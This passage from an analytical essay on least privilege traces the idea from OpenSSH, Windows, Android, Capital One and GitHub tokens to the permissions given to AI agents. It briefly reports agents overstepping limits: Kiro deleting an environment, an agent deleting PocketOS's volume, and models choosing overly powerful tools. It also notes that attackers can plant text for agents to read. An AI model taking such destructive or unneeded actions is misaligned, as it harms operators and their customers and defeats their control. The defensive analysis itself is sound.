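The researchers split the process in two:

1. A small process called the monitor keeps root. It starts a second process that has no special privileges and can open only an empty directory.
2. The second process handles everything that arrives from the network. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. To prove the server's identity, for example, it gets back a signature made with the server's private key, but never the key itself.
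3. The monitor accepts only the few requests that make sense at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives any other.
4. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process with that user's permissions. This process still has to ask the monitor for a terminal.

The last step was the hardest to build, because the new process had to take over a live connection along with its encryption and compression state. Even so, the researchers changed only about 950 of the program's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Two thirds of the code, counting libraries, then ran without root, and a login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775.

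According to Provos and colleagues, the split would have prevented attackers from gaining root through any of the five bugs. Some of those bugs were unknown when the researchers wrote the new code, so this is better evidence than a test on known bugs alone. An attacker who took over the second process could still try to overload the server or use it to connect to other machines.

Administrators had to do very little to get this protection. OpenSSH's developers first turned privilege separation on by default, and later OpenSSH documentation describes it as mandatory.

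### Windows users who worked as administrators

Windows XP, released in 2001, gave administrator rights by default to the accounts created during setup. This was convenient because many programs saved their settings in system folders and failed when an ordinary user ran them. Software makers had little reason to fix this while nearly all their customers were administrators, and the failures gave customers little reason to switch to ordinary accounts. As a result, a malicious program that a user opened by mistake could usually change anything on the computer, including its antivirus software.

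Microsoft tried to break this cycle with Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. Its User Account Control gave programs ordinary permissions even when an administrator started them, and displayed a prompt when a program needed more. To keep older software working, Vista also redirected some writes meant for system folders to a private folder for each user.

The prompts were unpopular. David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on the feature, told a security conference in 2008 that the company had added it to annoy users and so pressure software makers to stop requiring administrator rights. Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts in 2009 by exempting many changes to Windows' own settings, and researchers soon found that malicious programs could exploit those exemptions.

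A prompt that appears often gives weak protection, for the same reasons that people approve dangerous commands from AI agents. The new default of running most programs with ordinary permissions was probably the more lasting change, because users then told developers when their software needed administrator rights for no good reason.

### Android apps that asked for too much

Android gives each app its own permissions, which is much finer control than Unix or Windows offered. Version 2.2 defined 134 permissions. Developers listed the ones their app needed, and users had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

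In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues tested whether developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. They built a tool that used an app's code to work out the largest set of permissions it could need, and counted the app as over-privileged if it requested any others. They collected 940 apps, most of them popular. The tool flagged 323 of 900 apps, or 35.8%. In the other 40, which the researchers checked by hand, 7% of the permissions flagged as unnecessary were false alarms.

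Among the over-privileged apps whose code the tool could fully analyse, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements of 78 operations, but the researchers found 1,259 that required a permission. Some developers copied incorrect advice from message boards, or forgot to remove a permission they had used only for testing. Others requested a permission that a different app needed. Of the apps that requested camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission.

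Developers also had a reason to deliberately request more permissions than they needed. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested additional permissions, so developers who might want a permission later were better off requesting it at the start. Dark Reading describes the same habit in cloud services, which request everything they might ever use so that they don't have to ask again. The extra permissions made bugs in apps more dangerous, and the requests got users used to accepting long lists.

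Android 6.0, released in 2015, made apps request sensitive permissions one at a time while running. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied a three-year period in which developers could put off this change by staying on an older version, which let them keep broader access to user data but not get the newest features.

From August 2017, Google's app store also warned developers when their app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of similar apps requested, a threshold it later raised to 3%. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019), written by researchers at Google, reports that 59% of the 19,215 warned apps removed at least one permission. That figure overstates the warnings' effect, because 45% of apps with similarly unusual requests also removed a permission even though their developers never saw the warning.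 Developers removed only 5,725 (20%) of the 28,446 permissions that Google had warned them about, so at least 5,564 of the 11,289 apps that removed a permission kept every one named in their warnings.

Some of those permissions may have been necessary. Peddinti and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether an app needs a permission, so they left the decision to the developer.

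### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 an attacker named Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada that the bank Capital One stored with AWS. She found a misconfigured firewall in front of one of the bank's web applications and got it to pass a request to an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials. The service returned the credentials for the firewall's role.

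Thompson used those credentials to list more than 700 of the bank's storage buckets, which are containers for files in the cloud, and copy data out. According to the criminal complaint, the firewall's role did not normally list buckets. A broad role spares engineers from updating permissions whenever somebody adds a bucket, but a firewall that inspects web traffic has no obvious need to read credit card applications. If the role had been limited to the firewall's job, the same break-in would have been a much smaller incident.

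A US banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, and the bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' claims. In November 2019, AWS released a safer version of its credential service that blocks the simple kind of forwarded request Thompson used. Customers had to choose to require it, and AWS didn't make it the default for newly released types of virtual machine until 2024. The new version makes credentials harder to steal, but it doesn't reduce any role's permissions.

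Broad storage access remained common. In Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, more than 70% of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine with access to every bucket in the account.

### The 99.8% figure for GitHub workflows

A GitHub workflow is a file that tells GitHub to run tasks, such as tests, when someone changes a repository. GitHub gives each run a temporary token. For years this token could read and write to the repository by default, which was convenient because workflows that publish releases or update files worked without any setup.

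Broad permissions do harm when something in the workflow is malicious. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a 2026 attack in which compromised software packages ran inside workflows, took the token and used its write permission to post stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories.

Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and classed 99.8% as over-privileged because they had read and write access instead of read-only access. Only 900 workflows, or 0.2%, set their own permissions, so the 99.8% are those with no permissions setting in the workflow file.

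This definition doesn't account for what each workflow needed. The sample consisted of repositories whose workflows change the repository or use GitHub's API, so some of the workflows needed write access. Repository owners could also make the token read-only in their general settings, which don't appear in the workflow file. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much access was excessive, though it is good evidence that almost nobody changes a default in the workflow file.

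The broad default wasn't technically necessary. Koishybayev and colleagues note that GitLab's equivalent gave no write access to code by default, and developers who wanted it had to set up a separate key.

In April 2021 GitHub let developers choose narrower permissions for workflow tokens, but kept read and write access as the default (GitHub, 2021). In February 2023 it called that default "too permissive" and made read-only access the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). Existing repositories kept their settings. When GitHub later released a tool that recommends the minimum permissions for a workflow, it acknowledged that a significant number of workflows still had tokens that could write to everything.

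Each job in a workflow consists of steps that share one token. Moazen and colleagues counted a job as over-privileged if at least one step did not use all of the job's permissions. By this definition, 46.3% of 12,915 jobs in 500 workflows from highly rated repositories were over-privileged. The difference between this figure and the other study's 99.8% does not show an improvement, because the two studies measured different things.

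Much of this excess is harmless. The researchers ran 39 of the jobs they had classed as over-privileged and recorded what each step used. The runs confirmed that 38 had excess permissions, but only 14 did once the researchers ignored permission to read public material. Write permissions matter more. In a separate group of 42 over-privileged jobs, an average of six steps per job had write access, and only one needed it.

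### The 1% and 96% figures

Security companies have published several estimates of how much of their granted access people and programs use, including Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), its 2023 successor and Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. The largest study of workers comes from Oso, which sells permission controls for AI agents, and the security company Cyera. Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* summarises it.

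| Year | Source | Sample | Permissions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Microsoft | People and programs with cloud accounts | Less than 5%, for more than 90% of them |
| 2022 | Permiso, reported by Dark Reading | Cloud users and roles | 5.3% |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Cloud accounts in more than 500 risk assessments | 1% |
| 2024 | Microsoft | 209 million cloud accounts | 2% |
| 2026 | Oso and Cyera, reported by Security Buzz | 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions | 4% over 90 days |

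All these companies sell products that find or remove excess permissions, and Microsoft's 2023 report ends with an invitation to try one. Their samples also come largely from customers, who may have more excess permissions than other companies or may be more careful about them. In all the estimates, most granted access goes unused, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the vendors share an interest in reporting low use.

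The 1% figure is partly a result of how many permissions exist. More than half the accounts in Microsoft's 2023 assessments belonged to "super admins", which have every permission on every resource. The major cloud providers together offered more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator with all of them would have to use 400 to reach 1%, more than any job requires. The share of super admins is more alarming than the 1%, because someone who stole a random account's credentials would have at least an even chance of getting full control.

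The 96% of permissions that went unused in the Oso and Cyera study belonged both to workers who did nothing with their access for 90 days and to active workers who used only some of theirs. Active workers used 17% of their permissions, compared with 4% for all workers. If both percentages count permissions in the same way, active workers held only about a quarter of all permissions (4 ÷ 17 = 24%), and inactive workers held the rest. A company can remove many of the inactive workers' permissions by closing dormant accounts, which is far easier than working out which permissions each active employee needs.

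Microsoft had been publishing measurements of permission use in production since 2021, though mainly for cloud infrastructure rather than the business software that Oso and Cyera examined. Security Buzz nevertheless writes that nobody had measured it before the Oso and Cyera study.

### Unused is not the same as unneeded

The vendors' figures measure unused permissions, G − U, where G is what a principal holds and U is what it uses during some period. Least privilege concerns unneeded permissions, which are the excess privilege from the earlier formula, G − N, where N is what the principal's work needs.

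Emergency permissions are the clearest case of the difference. Suppose a company has to restore a database from backup once every two years on average, at random times. The chance that nobody uses the restore permission in a given 90 days is

e^(−90/730) ≈ 0.88

A 90-day record would therefore show no use of this permission 88% of the time, just as a three-month record could miss the permissions needed to replace a disk.

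An engineer who restores a database needs permission to do so for perhaps one day in two years. When a permission is used so rarely, the company has good reason to stop granting it permanently, but should keep it available. The company can issue it when somebody needs it, or attach it to an emergency account.

A permission can also look unused because nothing that needed it ran during the measurement. In an example from Moazen and colleagues, a workflow step that lists changed files needs permission to read pull requests when a pull request starts the workflow, but needs no permission when a direct change to the code starts it. They describe a policy built from observed use as a proposal that a developer should review, not as proof of least privilege.

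A program may also use a permission it doesn't need, and a record of use would then count that permission as justified. Kiro, for example, used its permission to delete when it deleted a whole environment to fix a problem.

Of the studies here, only Felt and colleagues' comes close to measuring unneeded permissions, because their tool looked for everything an app's code could need, including code that rarely runs. About a third of apps exceeded that generous limit, usually by one permission. This finding is much less dramatic than the 96% and 99.8% figures, but it is more informative about least privilege.

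### What the successful fixes had in common

Defaults had the largest effect. When GitHub made narrower tokens available but kept the broad default, 0.2% of workflows in the 2022 study set their own permissions. OpenSSH's developers turned privilege separation on for everyone and later removed the option to turn it off. A new default has limited effect if it applies only to new accounts. GitHub exempted existing repositories from its new default to avoid breaking their workflows, so those repositories kept the broad one.

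The platform also has to enforce the limit, so that a mistake does no harm. Among the over-privileged Android apps, 9% asked for permissions reserved mainly for the phone's manufacturer. Android ignored those requests, so the apps gained no extra access from them. Granite, a system built by Moazen and colleagues, enforces limits on each step of a workflow. It gives the step a substitute token, and a separate program uses the real token only for requests that the step's policy allows. Granite blocked all ten kinds of misuse that they tried, but it controls only the repository token, so it doesn't protect other passwords and keys that a workflow can read.

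The fixes that spread also required little work from each developer. Vista's redirected folders let old programs run unchanged without administrator rights. Granite runs existing workflows unmodified and slows each step by an average of 7.9%. The OpenSSH team did a difficult job once for everyone who used the program. GitHub's 2021 option, however, required each workflow's author to learn which permissions the workflow needed and list them.

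This comparison rests on a handful of cases that differ in many other ways. OpenSSH's maintainers could change the whole program, while Android and GitHub had to work with code from a huge number of outside developers. Google's warnings also had some success without changing any default, since developers who were warned removed permissions more often than developers of similar apps who were not. But the warned developers still kept 80% of the permissions they were asked to reconsider.

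Cloud providers and makers of agent software could do the equivalent for AI agents by starting each agent with read-only access, enforcing this outside the model and supplying narrow, ready-made roles. Azure SRE Agent, for example, has the Reader role by default. An operator can similarly write a single repair role for all its teams, so that each team doesn't have to design its own.

### Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it breaks

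Several of the older causes recur almost unchanged with AI agents. Steps in a GitHub job share one token, much as the tools of an MCP server often share one credential. Android developers copied incorrect permission lists from message boards, and the cluster-wide upgrade role described earlier came from a programming Q&A site. In both settings, people request access in advance because asking again is a nuisance.

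Companies can also pass workers' excess permissions directly to agents. The workers in the Oso and Cyera study had an average of 1,500 permissions each and used about 60 of them in 90 days. An agent given a copy of such a worker's access starts with about 1,440 permissions that the worker wasn't using.

People and agents differ in how they use those 1,440 permissions. People leave most of their permissions unused. They may not know they have them, they tend to repeat familiar tasks, and they worry about getting into trouble. Parkinson and colleagues say excess authority persists because people leave it unused, and point out that an agent does not fear an audit. An agent can also receive a full list of its tools at every step and consider any of them. In ToolPrivBench, six of eleven models often chose a powerful tool when a narrow one would have worked.

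Agents can also work much faster. Suppose a person and an agent each misuse a spare permission once in 10,000 tasks. A person who does 20 tasks a day would misuse one about every 500 working days, while an agent that does 2,000 a day would misuse one about every five days.

Security Buzz exaggerates in writing that giving agents excessive privileges "activates the dormant 96%". An agent may try any permission it holds, but no study shows that agents try most of them, and the best models in ToolPrivBench rarely took unnecessary access. Many of a worker's unused permissions are for systems that the agent's tasks would never involve. The danger comes from the few that look like a quick way to finish the task, such as permission to delete a volume that seems to be causing an error.

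Unused permissions were a risk even before AI agents held them. Security Buzz calls a worker who uses 17 of 100 permissions "a messy desk, not a crisis", on the grounds that human judgement and working hours limited the damage. That is reasonable for accidents but not for theft. Capital One's firewall did not normally list storage buckets, and its permission to do so was harmless until Thompson had the credentials. An agent makes this risk worse because an attacker may only need to plant text where the agent will read it, rather than steal a credential.

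Agents also make it harder to tell which permissions are unnecessary. Felt and colleagues could use an Android app's code to compute an upper limit on the permissions it needed, but an operator can learn little from an agent's code about which tools the model will call. Usage records are also less reliable, because an agent that habitually restarts servers with an administrator tool makes that permission look necessary. A reviewer would have to check whether a narrower tool could have done each job.

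Agents are easier to restrict than people in one respect. To find out which permissions an employee doesn't need, an operator has to remove some and wait for complaints. With an agent, the operator can copy 500 past tasks to a test cluster, run them with a narrower role and count how many fail. If none fail, the true failure rate on similar tasks is probably below 0.6%. The test won't cover emergencies absent from those 500 tasks, so the operator still needs a separate way to grant the permissions they require.

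## Why operators give AI agents root-level access

Rerunning an agent's past tasks under a narrower role takes engineers' time, as does every other way of finding excess privilege. Whether anyone spends that time depends on who pays for it and who benefits. This suggests an explanation for why broad grants persist even where everybody knows the rule of least privilege:

1. When an agent lacks a permission it needs, work stops immediately and people notice.
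2. Excess access costs nothing until something goes wrong.
3. The team that grants the access bears only a small part of the loss.
4. Nobody gains by removing the access later.
5. A team that follows its own interests will therefore grant broad access and leave it in place.

At the extreme, engineers give an agent root-level access because this prevents every kind of permission refusal, whereas adding a single missing permission prevents only one.

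### How well the evidence supports each premise

AWS lists expanding an agent's permissions after an access error, without checking whether the access was legitimate, among its customers' common mistakes. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an agent's call to another Google service had failed, and its developer wasn't sure which account the agent was using. One reply suggested adding the missing role to an account that Google's agents share by default. The role was narrow, but every other agent using that account would have received it too.

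Survey evidence for the first premise is less direct. When Palo Alto Networks, a security company, asked organisations what kept them from fixing security problems before releasing software, 39% cited business pressure to release quickly and 35% cited concerns about slowing development (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*). The question was about software flaws, but a team under that pressure probably has little patience for a blocked agent either.

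The second premise holds because serious losses are rare. Suppose a broad grant leads to a major loss in 2% of years and a narrow one in 0.5%. A manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance (0.98³) of seeing no loss with the broad grant, and a 98.5% chance with the narrow one. That manager will rarely learn from experience which choice was better. The premise is somewhat weaker for agents than for people, because an agent is more likely to try a permission a person would ignore.

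There is little evidence for the third premise. Pogorelec reports that 30% of organisations named undefined risk acceptance as a major barrier, meaning they had no clear criteria for who may accept a known risk. Problems can then reach production without agreement on who is responsible for them. This is consistent with teams avoiding the losses their decisions cause, but it doesn't measure how much of those losses they bear. Who bears the loss also depends on the company. Capital One paid its own fine, while at PocketOS the founder had to deal with the lost data himself. Some of the harm at PocketOS also fell on rental companies that had no say in the agent's permissions.

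On the fourth premise, AWS and Microsoft both describe excess permissions that nobody revisits. Neither gives a number, though both see many customers' systems. Removing access is also risky because, as Pogorelec notes, revoking a credential can disrupt services that depend on it, and companies often haven't documented which services those are. Colleagues will know whom to blame if an engineer removes a permission and breaks something, but nobody will find out if the removal prevents a disaster.

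Incentives don't explain every broad grant. Crane didn't know that the PocketOS token could delete volumes, and many Android developers requested unnecessary permissions by mistake. Incentives better explain why nobody finds and corrects such mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose that keeping an agent's access narrow takes a team 20 hours a year. This could mean handling 40 requests for missing permissions at half an hour each. At $150 an hour, the work costs $3,000. Suppose also that narrow access cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The firm's average yearly saving is

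(0.02 − 0.005) × $2,000,000 = $30,000

The firm gains $27,000 a year from narrowing access, after paying for the work, so it should want to do it. But a team that bears 5% of any loss saves only $1,500 on average and pays the whole $3,000, so it is $1,500 better off granting broad access.

In general, a team prefers narrow access when

s × L × (p₁ − p₂) > c

where s is the share of the loss that the team bears, L the size of the loss, p₁ and p₂ the yearly chances of a loss with broad and narrow access, and c the cost of keeping access narrow. Changing only the team's share gives these results:

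| Share of the loss the team bears | Team's average saving | Team's cost | Team's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,500 | $3,000 | Broad access |
| 10% | $3,000 | $3,000 | No preference |
| 20% | $6,000 | $3,000 | Narrow access |

These numbers are invented, and the reduction in risk is the hardest one to estimate. The firm would still recover the cost of narrow access if the yearly chance of the loss fell by only 0.15 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction assumed here. The team's choice depends much more on this estimate, because the team receives so little of the benefit.

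### Why agents strengthen the incentive

The simplest way to give an agent broad access is to let it use an engineer's existing credentials. This takes no setup, whereas granting narrower access takes 20 hours of work. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 53% of respondents said that their logs record agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal token, according to Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*.

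Agents also run into missing permissions more often than people do. Suppose 1% of tasks need a permission that a narrow role leaves out. A person who does 20 tasks a day is refused about once a week, while an agent that does 2,000 is refused about 20 times a day. Many of these refusals will come from the same missing permission, so they should become rarer as the operator fixes the role. But the first week is discouraging, and granting an administrator role would stop the refusals in minutes.

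The agent's work also tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants broader access than the repairs require because that is easier than redesigning the role. Each step looks reasonable at the time, and the access never gets narrower.

Companies buy agents to save labour, and an agent that keeps waiting for permission saves less. Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control company Teleport, writes in TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production* that engineers under pressure to deliver faster often resort to giving agents broad privileges. His company sells an alternative, so he has an interest in saying this, but his account fits the survey results on release pressure.

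### The default account in Google's Vertex AI

Vendors make some of these decisions before the customer has thought about permissions. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for building and running AI systems, lets developers choose an agent's identity. If they don't, the agent runs as a "service agent", an account that Google creates and manages and that other agents in the same project share.

For *Double Agents*, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 built a malicious agent in a test environment to find out what this account could do. By default, the account could read every file in every storage bucket in the customer's project, whether or not the agent's task involved them. An attacker who gained control of an agent could have done the same. This is far less than root-level access, since the researchers report permission to read the buckets but not to delete them, but it is still a lot of access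 for an agent that might only answer questions about one document.

Google responded mainly by explaining the default. It revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the shared account with one of their own. When another security company, XM Cyber, reported that people with few permissions could take over powerful service agents, Google said the services were "working as intended".

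Creating a custom account takes more work than accepting the default. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* has the developer create the account, give it a basic role, work out and add any other roles the agent needs, obtain permission to use the account, and specify it when deploying the agent.

Google has also developed a safer option called agent identity, which gives each agent its own account. Its advice about this option changed within a year:

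- In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* recommended it for test environments only. Some customers also had to switch off or rewrite a company-wide restriction on sharing before they could use it.
- By April 2026, Google recommended it over the shared accounts, although it was still a preview feature.
- By August 2026, it was no longer marked as a preview. New agent identities came with small default roles, which let an agent write logs, call models and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes.

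Although the advice changed, Google Cloud still stated in August that agents use the shared service agent by default. Developers can select the recommended option with one extra setting, as Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* shows. That is much less work than before, but the GitHub workflow tokens described earlier suggest that many developers will never change even one setting.

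Vendors also have an incentive to grant broad permissions by default. A new customer whose first agent fails with a permission error may give up on the product, but if an attacker later uses a working agent's excess access, the customer bears most of the loss. Google has another reason to be careful about changing the default, because doing so could break agents that already depend on the shared account's permissions.

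### Surveys of the access that agents have

Two security companies published surveys in 2026 that asked directly about the access agents or AI systems have. Teleport (2026) commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. Palo Alto Networks published its larger survey in November, and *Palo Alto Networks flags AI agents cloud security risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the sample.

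| | Teleport | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 205 leaders at US organisations with at least 500 employees | 2,800 cloud security executives and practitioners in 10 countries and 13 industries |
| Question | Do AI systems often have more access than a person in the same role? | May agents modify code, pipeline configurations or production environments? |
| Answer | 70% yes | 73% yes |
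| What the sponsor sells | Access control for infrastructure, including AI agents | Security products for cloud systems and AI |

Teleport's 70% combines the 51% of respondents who said that AI systems had slightly more access with the 19% who said significantly more, according to *2026 Research* (Pitts, 2026). The survey also covered much more than agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included answering questions in chat, automating compliance work and detecting incidents.

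Comparing an AI system's access with a person's also isn't a good test of least privilege. A diagnosis agent that covers the whole cluster may need to read more logs than any one engineer. An agent with the same access as an engineer would pass Teleport's comparison even if most of its permissions were unnecessary.

The Palo Alto Networks question has a different weakness. It groups permission to edit code, which a colleague may review before use, with permission to change a live system. An organisation whose agents only propose code changes could answer yes, so the 73% doesn't show how many agents can alter production, let alone how many have root-level access. Together, the surveys make it likely that organisations normally grant agents substantial access, but they don't show how much of that access is excessive.

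### Does broad access cause incidents?

In Teleport's most widely repeated result, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges its tasks needed. Pitts concludes that least-privileged access can reduce incident rates by up to 4.5 times, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

Organisations that grant broad access may also differ in other ways from those that grant narrow access. An organisation with hundreds of agents in production has more chances of an incident than one with a single chatbot, and it may also have granted more permissions. In the survey, organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the others, and Pitts suggests that the confident ones had deployed more complex agents. The same difference could explain part of the gap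 in incident rates between organisations with broad and narrow access.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 companies use AI heavily and 80% of them have an incident, whatever access they grant. Another 100 use it lightly and 15% have an incident, again regardless of access. If 90 of the heavy users and 20 of the light users grant broad access, the results are:

| Access | Heavy users | Light users | Companies with an incident | Incident rate |
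|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90 | 20 | 72 + 3 = 75 | 68% |
| Narrow | 10 | 80 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 22% |

Companies with broad access have three times the incident rate in this example, even though access has no effect at all.

Incidents may also affect what companies report about access, because a company that has just had one will probably investigate and may find excess permissions it would otherwise never have mentioned. The 59% of organisations that reported an incident also includes suspected cases. Of all respondents, 35% reported a confirmed incident and 24% reported only a suspected one.

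The sample is also small for such a precise comparison. If the two access groups make up the whole sample, an overall rate of 59% implies that about 146 organisations had over-privileged AI and 59 did not, so the 17% would represent about ten organisations.

Excess access can still cause an incident. At PocketOS, a token without the right to delete volumes would have prevented the deletion. But it is unknown how many incidents narrower access would prevent across a whole company. A company could find out by giving narrower roles to a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing the two halves a year later. Serious losses are rare, so it would have to count smaller events too, such as changes that engineers had to reverse.

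### When broad access is a reasonable choice

Some operators have good reasons to grant broad access, and the formula helps to separate these from excuses.

The case for broad access is clearest in emergencies. Suppose an outage costs a company $5,000 a minute and its agent waits 20 minutes for a missing permission. The delay costs $100,000, whereas narrow access saves $27,000 a year in the worked example, or $81,000 over three years. If this happened every three years, the company would be better off with broad access than with narrow access that couldn't be extended quickly.

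Emergencies are a strong reason to make extra access available quickly, but they don't do much to justify leaving it in place all year. If the company has four emergencies a year and a person turns on a broader role for one hour each time, the agent holds that role for 4 hours a year instead of 8,760. The risk won't fall by the same proportion, because calls tend to fail during emergencies, and agents in ToolPrivBench were more likely to use powerful tools after failures. The company also has to prepare and test the broader role beforehand, or it will take 20 minutes to find somebody who can turn it on.

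Broad access is also reasonable during a trial, provided that the agent works on a disposable copy without real data or useful credentials. The agent can then do little damage, and the team can learn which permissions it uses before writing a narrow role. Problems start when the trial succeeds and the broad role stays in place. Microsoft warns against giving an agent an owner or administrator role to unblock a pilot and never returning to it, and adds that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. If the role has an expiry date, it ends even when the team is too busy to review it, unless somebody asks for it again.

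For a small firm, broad access can be the cheaper choice. In the worked example, restricting the agent's access costs $3,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss by 1.5 percentage points, so the firm breaks even when the possible loss is $200,000. An owner who could lose at most $100,000 would reduce expected losses by only $1,500 a year and could sensibly keep the broad grant. Unlike the team in the large company, this owner bears the whole loss, so the owner's interests don't conflict with the firm's.

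Small firms can easily underestimate what they could lose. PocketOS was small, but the deleted volume held the records its customers relied on to run their businesses. Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could close the company, since saving a few thousand dollars in other years can't make up for bankruptcy. Separate backups and delayed deletion may be a better first investment for such a firm than detailed roles, because they limit the worst loss with fairly little ongoing work.

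Large companies sometimes also argue that their other controls make broad access safe. Wagner (2026) reports in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* that telecoms companies in the Palo Alto Networks survey had the tightest development pipelines of any sector and also gave agents the most freedom. They may have chosen this trade-off deliberately, but they were also the least worried, and confidence isn't good evidence of safety. According to Riley, 97% of all respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI systems, while only 36% could monitor AI behaviour in production. A company that relies on other controls should test whether they would stop a harmful command from an agent with a valid credential.

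### Safer defaults and internal charges

In the worked example, a team that bears 5% of losses saves $1,500 a year with narrow access, which pays for ten hours of work. If a vendor's ready-made role reduced the work from 20 hours to 5, the cost would fall to $750, and the team would choose narrow access even though it would still bear only 5% of losses. Defaults can therefore matter more than advice. Google could make agent identity the default for new agents and leave existing agents unchanged, as GitHub did with its read-only tokens.

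Google documents commands that grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation at once. It suggests using them for common permissions, such as writing logs, and granting data access to agents individually. But an engineer in a hurry could use the same commands to give every agent sensitive permissions.

A firm could instead change what the team pays. Making teams pay a larger share of losses would work in the formula, but it might lead them to hide incidents. Charging for access avoids that problem. In the worked example, any yearly charge above $1,500 for a broad role would make the narrow role cheaper for the team. The firm would have to keep the charge low for access that a team needs, or the team might avoid useful automation.

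### Standards and guidance

Most published guidance on agents is voluntary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry covers applications with too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Cloud providers' advice is also optional, and a customer who ignores it can still deploy an agent.

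Some older rules do bind certain operators, and they cover AI agents even though they weren't written with agents in mind. AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST's catalogue of security controls, applies to users and to processes acting for them. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, covers accounts that belong to applications and systems. A 2024 EU regulation under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive sets requirements for companies including cloud and data-centre providers.

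| Source | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AC-6 | Only the access that assigned tasks require | US federal agencies, for systems of moderate or high impact, and some suppliers through contracts |
| PCI DSS | Least privilege for application and system accounts, with periodic reviews | Companies that handle card data, through their contracts |
| EU regulation under NIS2 | Least privilege when assigning and revoking access rights | The cloud, data-centre and other digital providers it covers |
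| OWASP | Fewer tools, narrower permissions and human approval of high-impact actions | Nobody |
| AWS | No permissions at first, a permissions boundary, temporary credentials and a review every quarter | Nobody |
| Microsoft | A named owner for each agent, task-based roles and elevated access that expires | Nobody |
| Google | A separate identity for each agent | Nobody |

Even the binding rules, which require operators to grant only necessary access, let operators decide what access their agents need. A team that wants a broad role can usually justify it by describing the work broadly.

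### Audit, insurance and liability

An audit gives someone a reason to ask for that justification. It can also give staff credit for removing access, which they otherwise rarely get. But reviewers may approve long lists without reading them. A company with 200 agents that hold 60 permissions each would have 12,000 permissions to check every quarter. At ten seconds each, the review would take about 33 hours and still be superficial. Reviewers would do better to focus on permissions to delete data, read secrets or change roles, and let the rest expire unless their owners renew them.

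Auditors also need records that separate an agent's actions from a person's. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. Riley adds that 60% still need manual work to revoke access for non-human accounts. Giving each agent its own identity would be a sensible first step for those organisations.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to limit an agent's access. If an insurer covers 90% of the $2 million loss and never asks about permissions, narrow access saves the firm only $3,000 a year, which is also what it costs, so the firm has no financial reason to prefer it. If the insurer offers a lower premium for narrow access, the firm benefits every year, not only when it avoids a disaster. The insurer would have to check what the firm tells it. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy,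 alleging that a customer had misstated its use of multi-factor login, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A false answer about an agent's permissions could lead to a similar dispute, although permissions are much harder to summarise on a form.

Vendors could be held liable for the defaults they choose, but their contracts now commonly limit what they owe a customer for lost data. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover some destroyed data. However, they compensate only individuals and exclude data used for professional purposes, so they wouldn't cover a business whose agent deleted its production database.

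There is a reasonable economic case for making vendors bear more of these losses. If 1,000 customers each spend 20 hours narrowing the same default permissions, they spend 20,000 hours on work the vendor could largely do once. But the vendor can't know every customer's tasks or stop an administrator from later giving the agent a broader role. Making vendors pay for every deletion would therefore give customers less reason to be careful. Holding vendors responsible for the access their products grant by default, and customers for any access added later, would come closer to making each party bear the losses from its own decisions.
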